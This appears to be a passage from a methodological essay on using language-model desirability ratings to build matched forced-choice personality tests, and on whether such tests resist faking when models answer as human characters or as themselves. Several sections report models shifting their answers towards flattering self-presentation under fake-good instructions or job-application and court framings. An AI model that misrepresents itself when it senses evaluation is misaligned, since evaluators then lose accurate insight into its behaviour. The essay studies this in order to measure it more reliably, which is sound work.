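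The comparison has two larger limits. It used single words, while the questionnaire consists of statements such as "Seldom get mad" and "Rarely lose my composure", in which one word reverses the meaning. Some statements also have no one-word equivalent, such as "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists". The models rated it 4.90 on average, close to neutral, but people's ratings would probably depend on their politics. Researchers could test models on full statements without recruiting anyone by using the human ratings from Hughes and colleagues.

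The other limit is that people and models both rated a human being. The .95 is therefore agreement between two sets of person-target ratings.

### What each statistic detects

Okada and colleagues report only correlations, partly because the two scales differ. As *Machine individuality* (2026) notes in a similar comparison, a correlation stays the same if one rater's whole scale shifts or stretches. Other statistics measure other kinds of disagreement. In the invented example below, people and two models rate six words from 1 to 9.

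| Word | People | Model A | Model B | Residual for model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | −0.23 |
| Blunt | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | −1.16 |
| Quiet | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 | −0.39 |
| Cautious | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| Playful | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1.16 |
| Kind | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 0.23 |

Model A rates every word one point higher than humans do. Model B matches the human ratings for "cruel" and "kind" but reverses the order of the four words between them. A straight line fitted to all six words predicts the human rating from the model's, and a residual is the human rating minus that prediction. Model A's residuals are all zero.

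| Statistic | Model A | Model B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | .93 | How closely the ratings follow a straight line |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | .43 | Whether the words come in the same order |
| Absolute agreement | .91 | .94 | Whether the ratings are the same numbers |
| Mean difference | 1.0 | 0.0 | Whether one rater is more generous overall |
| Largest residual | 0.00 | 1.16 | How badly the line misses a single word |

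The absolute agreement figure is an intraclass correlation that counts a constant shift between raters as disagreement. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, such a shift matters when a researcher selects all faces above a fixed score, but not when they only want the highest- and lowest-rated faces.

Model B scores better than model A on absolute agreement and mean difference, but it is much worse for matching pairs. Model A's ratings differ from people's by a constant, which cancels out when a test builder subtracts one rating from another, so model A gives the right gap for every pair. Model B rates "blunt" 1.2 points above "playful", while people rate it 1.2 points below. Absolute agreement still favours model B because "cruel" and "kind" are so far apart that they dominate the calculation. Without those two words, model B's correlation with people's ratings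 falls from .93 to −1.

Stretching the rating scale changes the gaps between ratings but leaves the correlation intact. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an example with two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. Their ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

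Researchers can find such patterns by plotting the difference between two raters' scores against their average. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which one rater scored low cases higher and high cases lower than the other did. The plot made this obvious, although the rank correlation was .94.

### Telling good from bad

The real word ratings have something in common with the invented example. Britz and colleagues' words, like the German descriptors that Leistner and colleagues studied, form a good group and a bad group. The good words average about 1.6 and the bad ones about −1.5, and within each group the averages have a standard deviation of roughly 0.67. Across all 500 words the standard deviation is 1.68, of which the split between the groups alone would produce 1.54. Imagine a rater who could only tell good from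 bad, and gave every good word one rating and every bad word another. That rater's correlation with the human averages would be

1.54 / 1.68 = .92

The models' correlation of .95 with human ratings is better than that of a crude rater that only sorts words into good and bad, though by less than it first appears. The share of variance explained rises from about 84% to 90%, and this increase covers roughly two fifths of what the crude rater left unexplained. That implies a correlation of about .6 between human and model ratings within the good words or within the bad words. A similar calculation from the rank correlations gives nearly .8. Both estimates assume that the 100 sampled words resemble the full list and that models and people classify the same words as good.

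With a correlation of .95, the model's typical error is 0.52 points on the human scale (√(1 − .95²) × the standard deviation of 1.68), or about 0.7 points on a nine-point scale. Random error in the human averages is much smaller, at about 0.1 points. If the model's errors on different words are unrelated and it rates two words equally, the difference between their human ratings has a standard deviation of about 1 point (√2 × 0.7). The model's ratings are therefore too imprecise for a test builder who wants to match words to within half a point.

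People disagree about some words rated near the middle of the scale, so no single rating from a model could match most people's view of them. People's ratings of "controlled", for example, have a standard deviation of 1.83, compared with 0.73 for "trustworthy".

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, show more clearly how far a good–bad split can inflate a correlation. They compared four older models with 374 Americans who rated, from −4 to +4, how ethical various actions are. For 30 scenarios from earlier studies, the correlations were between .97 and .99. But no scenario had a human average between −1.96 and 2.40. A rater who gave all the good actions one score and all the bad actions another would also have reached .99.

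Schröder and colleagues then changed a few letters or words in each scenario so that it meant something different. For example, one scenario was about cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him", and the new version replaced "shame" with "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the reworded scenarios, the correlations between model and human ratings fell to between .46 and .64. Part of the fall is probably another range effect, since people's ratings of the new scenarios were closer together, but that cannot explain why GPT-4o-mini rated the two beard scenarios almost the same.

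Newer models may be better at noticing such changes. The result is still a reason for caution about AI-target ratings, because replacing "an adult person" with "an AI assistant" is also a small edit that may greatly change the right answer.

### Agreement for different reasons

People and models could also agree about adults for different reasons, and then disagree when the respondent is a machine. Wu and Dreher (2026) looked for such differences in reasons in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. Two human samples and five models judged a doctor who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one human sample, people's average judgements of the doctor's character correlated with the models' at .90 to .95.

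A correlation across four averages is weak evidence of agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached a correlation of .92 with human ratings even though it rated the silent doctor and the doctor who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale.

Human and model explanations of the behaviour also differed. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud and one who stayed silent almost the same on wanting to help others (a difference of −0.01 points), whereas every model rated the doctor who reported it higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. The difference was 2.15 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models that Okada and colleagues used as raters. People also saw more hostility in the doctor who reported the fraud, but the models' ratings of hostility showed little or no consistent change.

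Desirability ratings could hide the same problem. People may value ambition in an adult because it helps that person succeed, a reason that hardly applies to an AI assistant. A model might rate "ambitious" highly only because human texts use it as praise, and so give it the same rating for an adult and an AI assistant. Its ratings would then match people's ratings for adults but not for AI assistants.

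### A design with four sets of ratings

To find out, researchers would need people and models to rate the same items for both human and AI respondents. The table shows what a literature search found for each combination.

| Raters | For an adult | For an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People | Large norm sets, mostly of single words | No ratings of individual items |
| Models | Ratings of 100 items by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | No ratings of individual items |

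Everything except the respondent should stay the same, including the scale and its labels. Researchers should randomly assign each person to rate either adults or AI assistants, because someone who rates both may exaggerate the difference. They can then use each comparison between two cells to answer a separate question.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| People and models, both rating for an adult | Whether models know human norms about people |
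| People rating for an adult and for an AI | How people's standards change with the respondent |
| Models rating for an adult and for an AI | How models' ratings change with the respondent |
| People and models, both rating for an AI | Whether model ratings can replace human ones for AI |

If people and models disagree about an AI, the cause may have nothing to do with AI. A model that overrates an item for everyone will overrate it for an AI too. Comparing the two *changes* removes such errors:

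(people's rating for an AI − people's rating for an adult) − (models' rating for an AI − models' rating for an adult)

Suppose people rate "I seek to influence others" 5.8 for an adult and 2.9 for an AI assistant, while models rate it 6.1 and 5.2. People's rating drops by 2.9 points and the models' by 0.9, so the human change minus the model change is −2.0. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.8, the 95% margin of error on the human change is ±0.35, so a difference of 2 points would be easy to detect but a quarter of a point would not.

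This pattern would suggest that models have learned human norms about people but apply a different standard to AI systems. It could also arise if the models had not learned what people want from AI. To separate these explanations, researchers should also ask the models to predict the average human rating for an AI assistant. If a model predicts about 2.9 for the influence item but gives 5.2 as its own rating, it has learned the human standard and uses a different one. If it also predicts 5.2, its own rating probably reflects a wrong estimate of what people want from AI.

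Agreement between human and model ratings should hold for many items and for models from several companies. Researchers should report it separately for good, bad and middling items, because a few obvious virtues and vices can produce a high overall correlation on their own.

### What the available data suggest about AI

Several studies offer indirect evidence about the two empty AI cells. People and models seem to agree on some priorities. In the instructions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, people requested truthfulness most often and never requested self-respect or social recognition. When Yazan had four models choose which of their own qualities a future update should improve, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons on average and pride only 9.7%. The match is loose, because neither result shows that people or models consider the less favoured qualities undesirable. The models also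 differed widely, and Qwen3.8-27B chose honesty in only half of the comparisons that included it.

People would probably rate some answers as much less desirable from an AI than from an adult. In a March 2024 survey of 1,498 UK adults, reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?*, 61% opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness and 19% were in favour, although few people would object to a friend doing so. Yet 52% accepted a chatbot saying it was "happy to help", and only 26% saw this as a problem. An item about expressing happiness could therefore get a high or low rating depending on which kind of remark raters imagined.

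These values may also vary more between cultures than values for people do. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), participants chose between paired descriptions of AI. Among European Americans, 24% chose an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 44% of African Americans and 82% of Chinese participants. For an AI that keeps up a personal connection with people, the shares were 21%, 36% and 66%. A model's rating for "an AI assistant" could match one group's ratings and be far from another's, so a comparison with human ratings needs to name the population that gave them.

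### When to use model ratings

There is a good case for using models to rate items meant for human respondents. Okada and colleagues needed only 40 requests to get 1,000 word ratings from each model, and the averages agreed with human norms about as well as a second human study did. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested a related judgement, how appropriate behaviour is in 555 everyday scenarios, and GPT-4.5's ratings explained 89% of the variance in average human ratings. Ratings this accurate are good enough for removing very flattering items from a pool or choosing candidates for matching. An error of 0.7 points is too large for choosing the final pairs, so a test builder should have people rate those items.

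Conde and colleagues stress that researchers should check model ratings against human norms. Schröder and colleagues cite the objection that anyone who has to collect human data for the check could simply use that data instead. This objection is convincing for a questionnaire of 100 items, which a few hundred people can rate in a single online survey. It is less convincing for a pool of several thousand items, where people could rate a random sample and models could rate the rest. The sample has to include enough items of middling desirability to show whether the models can order them.

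There are no human norms for checking desirability ratings for AI respondents. Agreement between models is a poor substitute, because similar training could make their ratings reflect a shared standard for a good assistant that people do not hold. There is a hint of this in Contreras's results for Responsiveness. Okada and colleagues advise collecting new desirability ratings for new languages, cultures and domains, and switching from human to AI respondents is at least as large a change.

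Any claim about what people find desirable in an AI therefore needs new human ratings. Two groups of 200 people, each rating 100 items for one kind of respondent, would provide these ratings. Collecting model ratings for both kinds of respondent would take 240 requests to each model, with the items sent in batches of 25 and each batch repeated 30 times.

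## Building matched pairs, and what the wrong values do to them

Desirability values reduce flattering answers only when a test builder uses them to decide which statements to present together. Okada and colleagues did this with the ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published their pairing method and the 30 resulting pairs. The ratings measured how desirable each statement is for a person, which suited models playing human characters, but another researcher could easily give the same pairs to a model answering as itself. Whether the pairs would still be matched depends on how the values change when the respondent is an AI, and some changes disrupt the matching much more than others.

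### How the algorithm chooses pairs

Okada and colleagues started with the 100 rated statements and dropped two about voting, because how people vote depends on their politics and country as well as their personality. The other 98 can form 4,753 different pairs. The researchers allowed only pairs whose statements measure different Big Five traits, then used optimisation software to choose 30 of them in two stages:

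1. Find how small the largest desirability gap in a set of 30 pairs can be.
2. Among the sets that achieve this, choose the one with the smallest total of squared gaps.

The first stage prevents one badly matched pair among 29 excellent ones, which could result from minimising only the total. The second stage reduces the gaps in the remaining pairs. It squares the gaps, so one gap of 0.10 counts as much as four of 0.05.

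The chosen set also has to satisfy several balance rules.

| Rule | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| Each statement appears at most once | No single statement dominates the test |
| Each trait appears in 12 pairs | All five traits get the same number of comparisons |
| Each combination of two traits appears in three pairs | No trait competes mainly against one other |
| Between 12 and 18 pairs are mixed | Some pairs set a statement describing more of its trait against one describing less of its trait |
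| At least 30% of each trait's statements point each way | No trait relies almost entirely on statements pointing one way |

The largest gap in the final test is 0.18 points on the nine-point scale, and the average gap is 0.03. Nine of the 30 pairs have no gap to two decimal places. The table shows one of these and the worst-matched pair, whose gap was calculated from unrounded values.

| First statement | Value | Second statement | Value | Gap |
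|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do things according to a plan (conscientiousness) | 7.93 | Have a vivid imagination (openness) | 7.93 | 0.00 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (agreeableness) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (openness) | 7.62 | 0.18 |

This is much closer than test builders usually require. *A Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Forced-Choice Questionnaire Assembly* (Escudero, Sorrel and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.50 on a five-point scale as a common limit for pairs whose statements point the same way, equivalent to one point on a nine-point scale. However, the 0.18 measures only how closely the models' ratings match, and those ratings may differ from what people think.

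### Why mixed pairs are hard to match

The rule about mixed pairs exists because a choice between two statements that point the same way gives little information about a respondent's overall level. Someone who plans a lot and is very imaginative may find it as hard to choose between "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" as someone who plans little and is unimaginative. Replacing the second statement with "Do not like poetry" would separate them, since the first person would choose the planning statement and the second might well choose the poetry statement, but the two statements would no longer be equally flattering.

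In *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a tension between measuring traits well and resisting faking. They think a compromise is possible, and cite a simulation in which 20% mixed pairs were enough for reliable scores, provided the statements were good indicators of their traits.

The test by Okada and colleagues nominally has twice that share. Of its 30 pairs, 12 are mixed, the minimum the rules allow, but all 12 include a statement about neuroticism, the only one of the five traits for which a high score is undesirable. "Remain calm under pressure" therefore counts as pointing away from its trait, while its partner, "Respect others", points towards agreeableness. The pair is formally mixed, yet both statements are highly flattering. If the researchers had scored emotional stability instead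 of neuroticism, the same statements would form no mixed pairs.

Every pair contains either two desirable statements or two undesirable ones. If a respondent became more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and calm, all by the same amount, its answers would change only to the extent that some statements reflect the traits they measure more strongly than others. Fake-good instructions push scores in the same direction, so the test would hide much of the change whether it was faked or real.

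The pairing method could not correct for this, because it uses only desirability, trait and direction, not how strongly each statement reflects its trait. Escudero and colleagues compared four methods of assembling forced-choice tests and got the most reliable scores from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters promising sets of pairs. Test builders who already have estimates of how strongly each statement reflects its trait can use such a method to look for pairs that are both matched and informative.

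### How choices become trait scores

Forced-choice tests are traditionally scored by giving a point to the trait of each chosen statement. Every respondent then gets the same total, so nobody can score above average on all the traits. To avoid this, *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) built on an idea that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each statement has a utility for the respondent, which in a personality test means how well it seems to describe them at that moment. The respondent chooses the statement with the higher utility. Researchers cannot observe utilities, but they can estimate them from many choices.

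In the version that Okada and colleagues used, a statement's utility is

u = aθ

where θ is the respondent's score on the trait and *a* is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. The value of *a* is negative for a statement that describes the opposite of its trait. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". The probability of an answer at or beyond a given point towards the right is

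P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(u_R − u_L)/√2 − κ]))

where *u_R* and *u_L* are the utilities of the right and left statements, and κ is a threshold showing how large the difference must be before that answer becomes more likely than not. Each pair has six thresholds, one for each step between neighbouring answers. Dividing by √2 compensates for the fact that the difference between two independent utilities varies more than either utility alone.

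Suppose a respondent is one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness and average in openness. Planning is on the left and imagination is on the right, both strengths are 1, and the threshold is 0. The utility difference is then −1, and the probability of leaning towards imagination is 33%. If the respondent's two trait scores were swapped, the probability would be 67%.

The software estimates the strengths, thresholds and trait scores together, finding values within a plausible range that fit all the respondents' answers. Anything that makes a respondent favour one statement can therefore affect a trait score, even if it is unrelated to the trait.

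### Adding a pull towards looking good

Desirability does not appear anywhere in this model. One way to include it is to add a term to each utility:

u = aθ + ws

Here *s* is how desirable the statement is for this kind of respondent, and *w* is how strongly the respondent is pulled towards looking good under the current instructions. For a language model, the pull is only a tendency in its answers and does not imply a motive. The difference between the two utilities becomes

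u_R − u_L = (a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L) + w(s_R − s_L)

If the two statements are equally desirable, the last term, w(s_R − s_L), is zero no matter how strong the pull is. This is Edwards's reasoning in algebraic form. If the statements differ in desirability, the term favours the more desirable one.

The *s* in this formula is a statement's desirability for the respondent taking the test. Matching statements on person-target ratings makes s_R − s_L close to zero for people, but the same two statements can differ greatly in desirability for an AI.

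Models of how people fake on Likert items use a similar term. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, give each respondent a faking score and weight it by how desirable each response option is in the given setting. In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, a 2026 study using the same approach, the weights came from raters who imagined applying for a police traineeship. These weights apply to response options rather than whole statements, so unlike the simpler *ws*, they can describe an item for which "agree" looks better than "strongly agree".

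Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, instead assumes that a respondent answers each block of statements either honestly or according to desirability, and is more likely to fake when one order of the statements is clearly best. Matching also reduces faking in this model, but the size of the effect would not follow the formula above. The calculations below therefore show how errors in the values can affect scores, but not how large the effects will be in practice.

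### Evidence that the pull varies

The pull *w* seems to depend on both the model and the setting. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 1,000 multiple-choice scenarios for each of three unpleasant traits: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. In the prompts, the researchers told the models in one condition that their answers were private, and in others that they were applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre or undergoing a court evaluation.

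Most models gave fewer manipulative and narcissistic answers when applying for the job. The changes were generally smaller for the court evaluation and varied in size between models. The prompts described only the situation and did not ask the models to look good.

Another setting in the study shows that *s* can also change. When the job was a leadership post that involved decisions harmful to employees, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. Ruthlessness may seem desirable in such a job. Popa and colleagues recorded only answers, which cannot distinguish a stronger tendency to give desirable answers from a change in which answers a model treats as desirable.

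### One pair worked through

"Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" both have a desirability value of 7.93 for an adult. Nobody has published their values for an AI assistant, so the AI figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose planning gets 8.2 and imagination only 6.0, perhaps because some raters associate imagination with making up facts. Suppose also that a fake-good instruction adds a pull of 0.5 for each point of desirability.

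The instruction then changes the utility difference by

0.5 × (6.0 − 8.2) = −1.1

Dividing by √2 gives −0.78. If a model answering as itself was equally likely to lean either way before the instruction, its probability of leaning towards imagination falls to 1 / (1 + exp(0.78)), or about 31%. For a model playing a human character, the two values are equal, so the probability stays at 50%.

| Extra pull per point | Leaning towards imagination, human character | Leaning towards imagination, AI assistant |
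|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% |

With strengths of 1, the change at a pull of 0.5 is exactly what this pair would show if the model's openness had fallen by 1.1 standard deviations. The effect on the final score would be much smaller if the other 11 openness pairs were well matched.

Frick's human data contain a similar case. Thirty-three psychology students rated how well each statement fitted social norms, and the test builders used these ratings to match statements in blocks of three. Later, 592 people answered as if applying for a master's programme in psychology. In one block, the order that Frick's model estimated as most likely among fakers put "I tend to be very particular about things" ahead of "I have a vivid imagination". The imagined application may have changed what counted as desirable, or the original ratings may have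 been too imprecise to match the statements.

### What the thresholds can absorb

If every respondent had the same pull, a mismatched pair would not harm trait scores. The term w(s_R − s_L) would be the same for everyone, and the software could account for it by moving the pair's thresholds, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares let it estimate freely. Respondents would then need more openness to choose the imagination statement.

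In practice the pull differs between respondents. Seitz and colleagues cite an estimate that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their good qualities, while others do not. If *w̄* is the average pull across all the answers used to fit the model, the extra term splits into two parts:

w(s_R − s_L) = w̄(s_R − s_L) + (w − w̄)(s_R − s_L)

The thresholds can absorb the first part because it is the same for everyone. The second part depends on how far a respondent's pull is from the average, so the thresholds cannot absorb it and it ends up in the trait scores.

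The average also depends on which answers go into the fit. Okada and colleagues fitted a single model to the answers from all nine language models under both honest and fake-good instructions. Suppose a test for AI respondents did the same, with a pull of 0 under the honest instruction and 0.5 under the fake-good one, for an average of 0.25. For the planning and imagination pair, the thresholds would absorb half of the −1.1. Honest answers would then appear to favour imagination by 0.55, and fake-good answers to favour planning by the same amount.

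The difference between the two instructions is still the full 1.1, so a researcher who compares them can still see the mismatch after pooling the answers. But pooling also makes the scores from honest answers wrong. According to Frick, the usual approach is to estimate the thresholds and strengths from answers in a low-stakes setting and keep them fixed for a high-stakes one. In this example, that would leave the honest scores correct and put the whole error into the fake-good scores.

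Comparisons between language models have the same problem. If two models have the same traits but one favors desirable answers more strongly, a mismatched pair makes them look different even under identical instructions.

### Which changes in value do harm

Many differences between person-target and AI-target ratings would not affect a matched test. If every statement were one point less desirable for an AI, the change would cancel within each pair. If every value were half as far from neutral, exact matches would stay exact and small gaps would shrink.

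The test by Okada and colleagues would be unaffected even if every flattering statement became one point more desirable and every unflattering one became one point less desirable, because each pair contains either two flattering statements or two unflattering ones. Raters who hold AI systems to a higher standard than people could produce this shift.

The damage is greatest when the change affects only one trait. Suppose people care less about openness in an AI than in a person, so that flattering statements about openness lose two points and unflattering ones gain two. With a pull of 0.5 relative to the average, all 12 pairs that include openness shift by one unit in the same direction. The respondent then chooses "Have a vivid imagination" less often and "Do not like poetry" more often.

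A real difference of one standard deviation between openness and the other traits would produce exactly the same answers if all the strengths were 1, so nothing in the fit would look wrong. Since these pairs mainly reveal differences between traits, the software would probably spread the error across all five scores. If it keeps their average at zero, with neuroticism reverse-scored, openness falls by 0.8 standard deviations and each of the other traits improves by 0.2. The respondent would seem less imaginative than it is, and slightly kinder, calmer, more careful and more outgoing.

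The result depends on which statements change. If all 12 openness statements lost two points, including the unflattering ones, about a third of the error would remain. The eight statements that describe more openness would lower the score, and the four that describe less would raise it, cancelling the rest of the error.

Evidence from humans suggests that the desirability of a single trait can change with the job. Frick describes a study in which people told to fake their answers claimed to be more agreeable when applying to be a nurse than when applying to be a manager. If test builders matched statements using ratings for managers, nurse applicants would find the agreeable statements more attractive than the ones they were paired with. This may be one reason the best answers in *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response* still differed between jobs in closely matched blocks. Replacing the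 human applicant with an AI could change a trait's desirability much more than changing the job does.

A few wrong pairs matter less in a long test. Lin and Brown (2016), in *Influence of Context on Item Parameters in Forced-Choice Personality Assessments*, compared two versions of a 104-block workplace questionnaire, one with four statements per block (62,639 respondents) and one with three (22,610 respondents). A few statements worked significantly differently depending on what appeared beside them, but estimates of people's traits remained stable. This is only partly reassuring for Okada and colleagues' test, because it has only 30 pairs to average over and because the changes Lin and Brown found were caused by neighbouring statements, not by a new kind of respondent.

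### How far matched pairs can drift apart

A correlation between the two sets of ratings gives a rough idea of how many pairs would stop matching. Suppose that person-target and AI-target ratings have the same standard deviation σ and follow a straight line with a correlation of *r*. The line then predicts each AI value with an error whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − r²). Two statements with identical person values have the same predicted AI value, so any gap between them comes from the two errors. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the gap is

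σ√(2(1 − r²))

The table uses a σ of 2.8, slightly less than the spread of the 60 statements in the final test. The last two columns assume that the gaps are normally distributed. These figures are also illustrations, because nobody appears to have measured *r* for these statements.

| Correlation between the two sets | Standard deviation of the gap | Pairs more than 1 point apart | Expected number out of 30 |
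|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | 0.56 | 7% | 2 |
| .95 | 1.24 | 42% | 13 |
| .80 | 2.38 | 67% | 20 |

Thirteen of the 30 pairs would exceed the one-point limit at a correlation of .95, even though every pair was perfectly matched on the original values. A correlation that high would usually count as excellent agreement.

Trait scores can still be usable with gaps of this size. With a pull of 0.5, a gap of 1.24 points shifts the utility difference by 0.62. If these shifts are unrelated to the traits, many cancel across a trait's 12 pairs. Under the assumptions in the openness example, the remaining error in each score is typically about 0.14 standard deviations.

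The error in the openness example was 0.8. Yet if the 12 openness statements changed by two points as described there and the other 48 stayed the same, the two sets of values would also correlate at .95. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether an AI's scores would be slightly or badly wrong. The average change for each trait, with the sign reversed for unflattering statements, is much more informative.

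### Matching the pairs again

A test builder with AI-target ratings could run the same algorithm on them. For a test meant for both human characters and AI assistants, the algorithm could use the larger of each pair's two gaps, one from the human ratings and one from the AI ratings, so that it chose only pairs that match reasonably well for both. Fewer pairs would qualify, and the worst gap would probably be larger than 0.18.

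The supply of usable statements may be a bigger obstacle. The balance rules require 12 statements per trait, and the pool has only about 20. If more than about eight statements for any one trait were meaningless for an AI, no set of 30 pairs could satisfy the rules. Extraversion might run short first, since its statements include "Am the life of the party" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". The test builder would then have to write new statements about what AI systems do and collect ratings for them.

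## Whether matching works, and how to check the values

Okada and colleagues had nine language models answer their 30 matched pairs under two instructions, one to be honest and one to make a good impression. The instruction changed the scores far less than it did when the models rated the same statements one at a time. But the models were playing human characters, so ratings of how desirable a statement is for a person suited the task, and the experiment did not test a model answering as itself.

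### Nine models playing 50 people

Okada and colleagues invented 50 characters by drawing five trait scores for each at random, with the same correlations between traits as studies have found in people. They turned the scores into written descriptions, using words such as "extremely" or "a bit" for the strength of a trait, and told each model to answer as the character described would.

Each model played each character four times, answering two questionnaires under two instructions. One questionnaire had 60 Likert items, and the other had 30 pairs made from the same 60 statements. The model was instructed first to present itself as it really is, and then to present itself in the best possible light. This produced 81,000 answers.

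For each model and trait, the researchers subtracted every character's honest score from its fake-good score, and then calculated

d_z = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

A positive value means a move in the desirable direction. Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons for each format. All 45 shifted significantly towards the desirable end with Likert items, but only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant with matched pairs.

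The other 41 shifts may not have been zero. With 50 characters and a correction for 45 tests, d_z has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues call a shift negligible only if it is no larger than 0.2, and they report that some models still had larger shifts.

They also describe the Likert shifts as similar in size to those of people told to fake, but this comparison is rough. A small shift can produce a large d_z if it is nearly the same for every character. For example, shifts that average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15 give a d_z of 2. Studies of people usually divide by the standard deviation of the scores instead. If that were 1, the same shifts would give an effect size of 0.3.

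### What the matched pairs cost

A test that measured nothing would also resist faking, so Okada and colleagues correlated the scores from honest answers with the trait scores they had assigned to the characters. Likert items often recovered the assigned scores better than matched pairs did. Most of the correlations for matched pairs were .50 or above, which the researchers class as acceptable. Their threshold for strong is .70. At .50, the test scores would account for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned scores.

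Part of the loss may come from the number of answers, since the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 choices. Suppose 60 ratings correlate at .90 with the assigned scores, and the only problem is random error in single answers. Halving the number of ratings would lower the correlation to about .83. The shorter test could explain a modest loss, but not a fall to .50. A larger loss would more likely come from the pairs themselves, which reveal little about a character's overall level when both statements are equally flattering.

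The pairs differed from the Likert items both in format and in being matched. The experiment also had no unmatched pairs for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the desirability values.

The larger limit is that the characters were all people. Okada and colleagues suggest that their approach is also relevant to AI assistants, tutors and mental-health chatbots with an assigned role. In those cases the character is an AI, so the pairs would first need AI-target values.

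### Models answering as themselves

In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how well the statements in a 120-item Big Five questionnaire fitted their own "nature as an AI". In the forced-choice version, the models ranked statements in blocks of three.

The same six models had rated the statements' desirability from 1 to 10. The prompt used the phrase "the degree of social desirability" without naming a respondent, so a model could have rated the statements as answers from a person or from an AI. The matching was also loose, since ratings within a block could differ by up to two points.

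In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion. Extraversion was much lower in the forced-choice format. Li, Shi and colleagues think the lower score is closer to the truth because language models have no real need for parties or friends.

The answer options could also explain the difference. The midpoint of the Likert scale was labelled "Neutral or not relevant", so a model could rate a statement about parties 4 out of 7. The forced-choice version had no such option, so a model would probably rank an irrelevant statement last. Of the 24 extraversion statements, 18 describe extraversion and 6 describe introversion. Ranking a statement last subtracts a point if it describes extraversion and adds one if it describes introversion, so a model that ranked all 24 last would score −18 + 6 = −12 and appear strongly introverted.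 If it did the same with the agreeableness statements, most of which describe disagreeable behaviour, it would score +10 and appear kind.

Li, Shi and colleagues also report higher consistency for forced choice (.78 to .93) than for Likert items (.33 to .85), but the two indices measure different things. The Likert index compares a trait's positive statements with its reversed ones, while the forced-choice index measures whether a ranking stays the same when the statements appear in a different order. Even random rankings would score about .66 on the forced-choice index.

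The study showed that models will complete a forced-choice test about themselves. It had no fake-good condition, so it cannot show whether forced choice reduced flattering answers.

### Faking in tests for people

Researchers have compared the formats many more times with human respondents. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, combined studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes settings with scores in real or simulated high-stakes ones. Scores were on average only 0.06 standard deviations higher in the high-stakes settings.

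Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, used only studies with comparable forced-choice and single-stimulus versions of a test. Faking raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations in the forced-choice format and by 0.75 when items were answered one at a time. For traits that were desirable in the setting, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99.

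The gap between 0.06 and 0.41 may partly reflect which traits go into the average. Applicants have little reason to exaggerate a trait the employer doesn't care about, and Cao and Drasgow found more inflation for traits relevant to the job. In forced choice, favouring one trait can lower the score on another, so the average change across all traits can be small even when the score on one of them changes a lot.

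Okada and colleagues used the graded form of forced choice. Using answers from more than 4,000 people, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign researchers found that grading made forced-choice scores more reliable and the test easier to answer. The graded test was still harder to fake than a Likert questionnaire.

### Matching against mixed pairs

Cao and Drasgow found that forced-choice tests resisted faking better when their statements were balanced in desirability, but they were comparing different tests in different studies. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested matching directly by building four forced-choice tests from the same 60 statements, using desirability ratings from job applicants. Each test had 20 blocks of three statements, some of them mixed.

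More than 2,000 people answered one of the four tests honestly, along with a Likert version. Three months later, about 55% of them returned and answered again as if applying for their dream job.

| Version | Mixed blocks out of 20 | Average desirability gap (five-point scale) | Inflation when faking | Correlation with honest Likert scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest matching | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | .81 |
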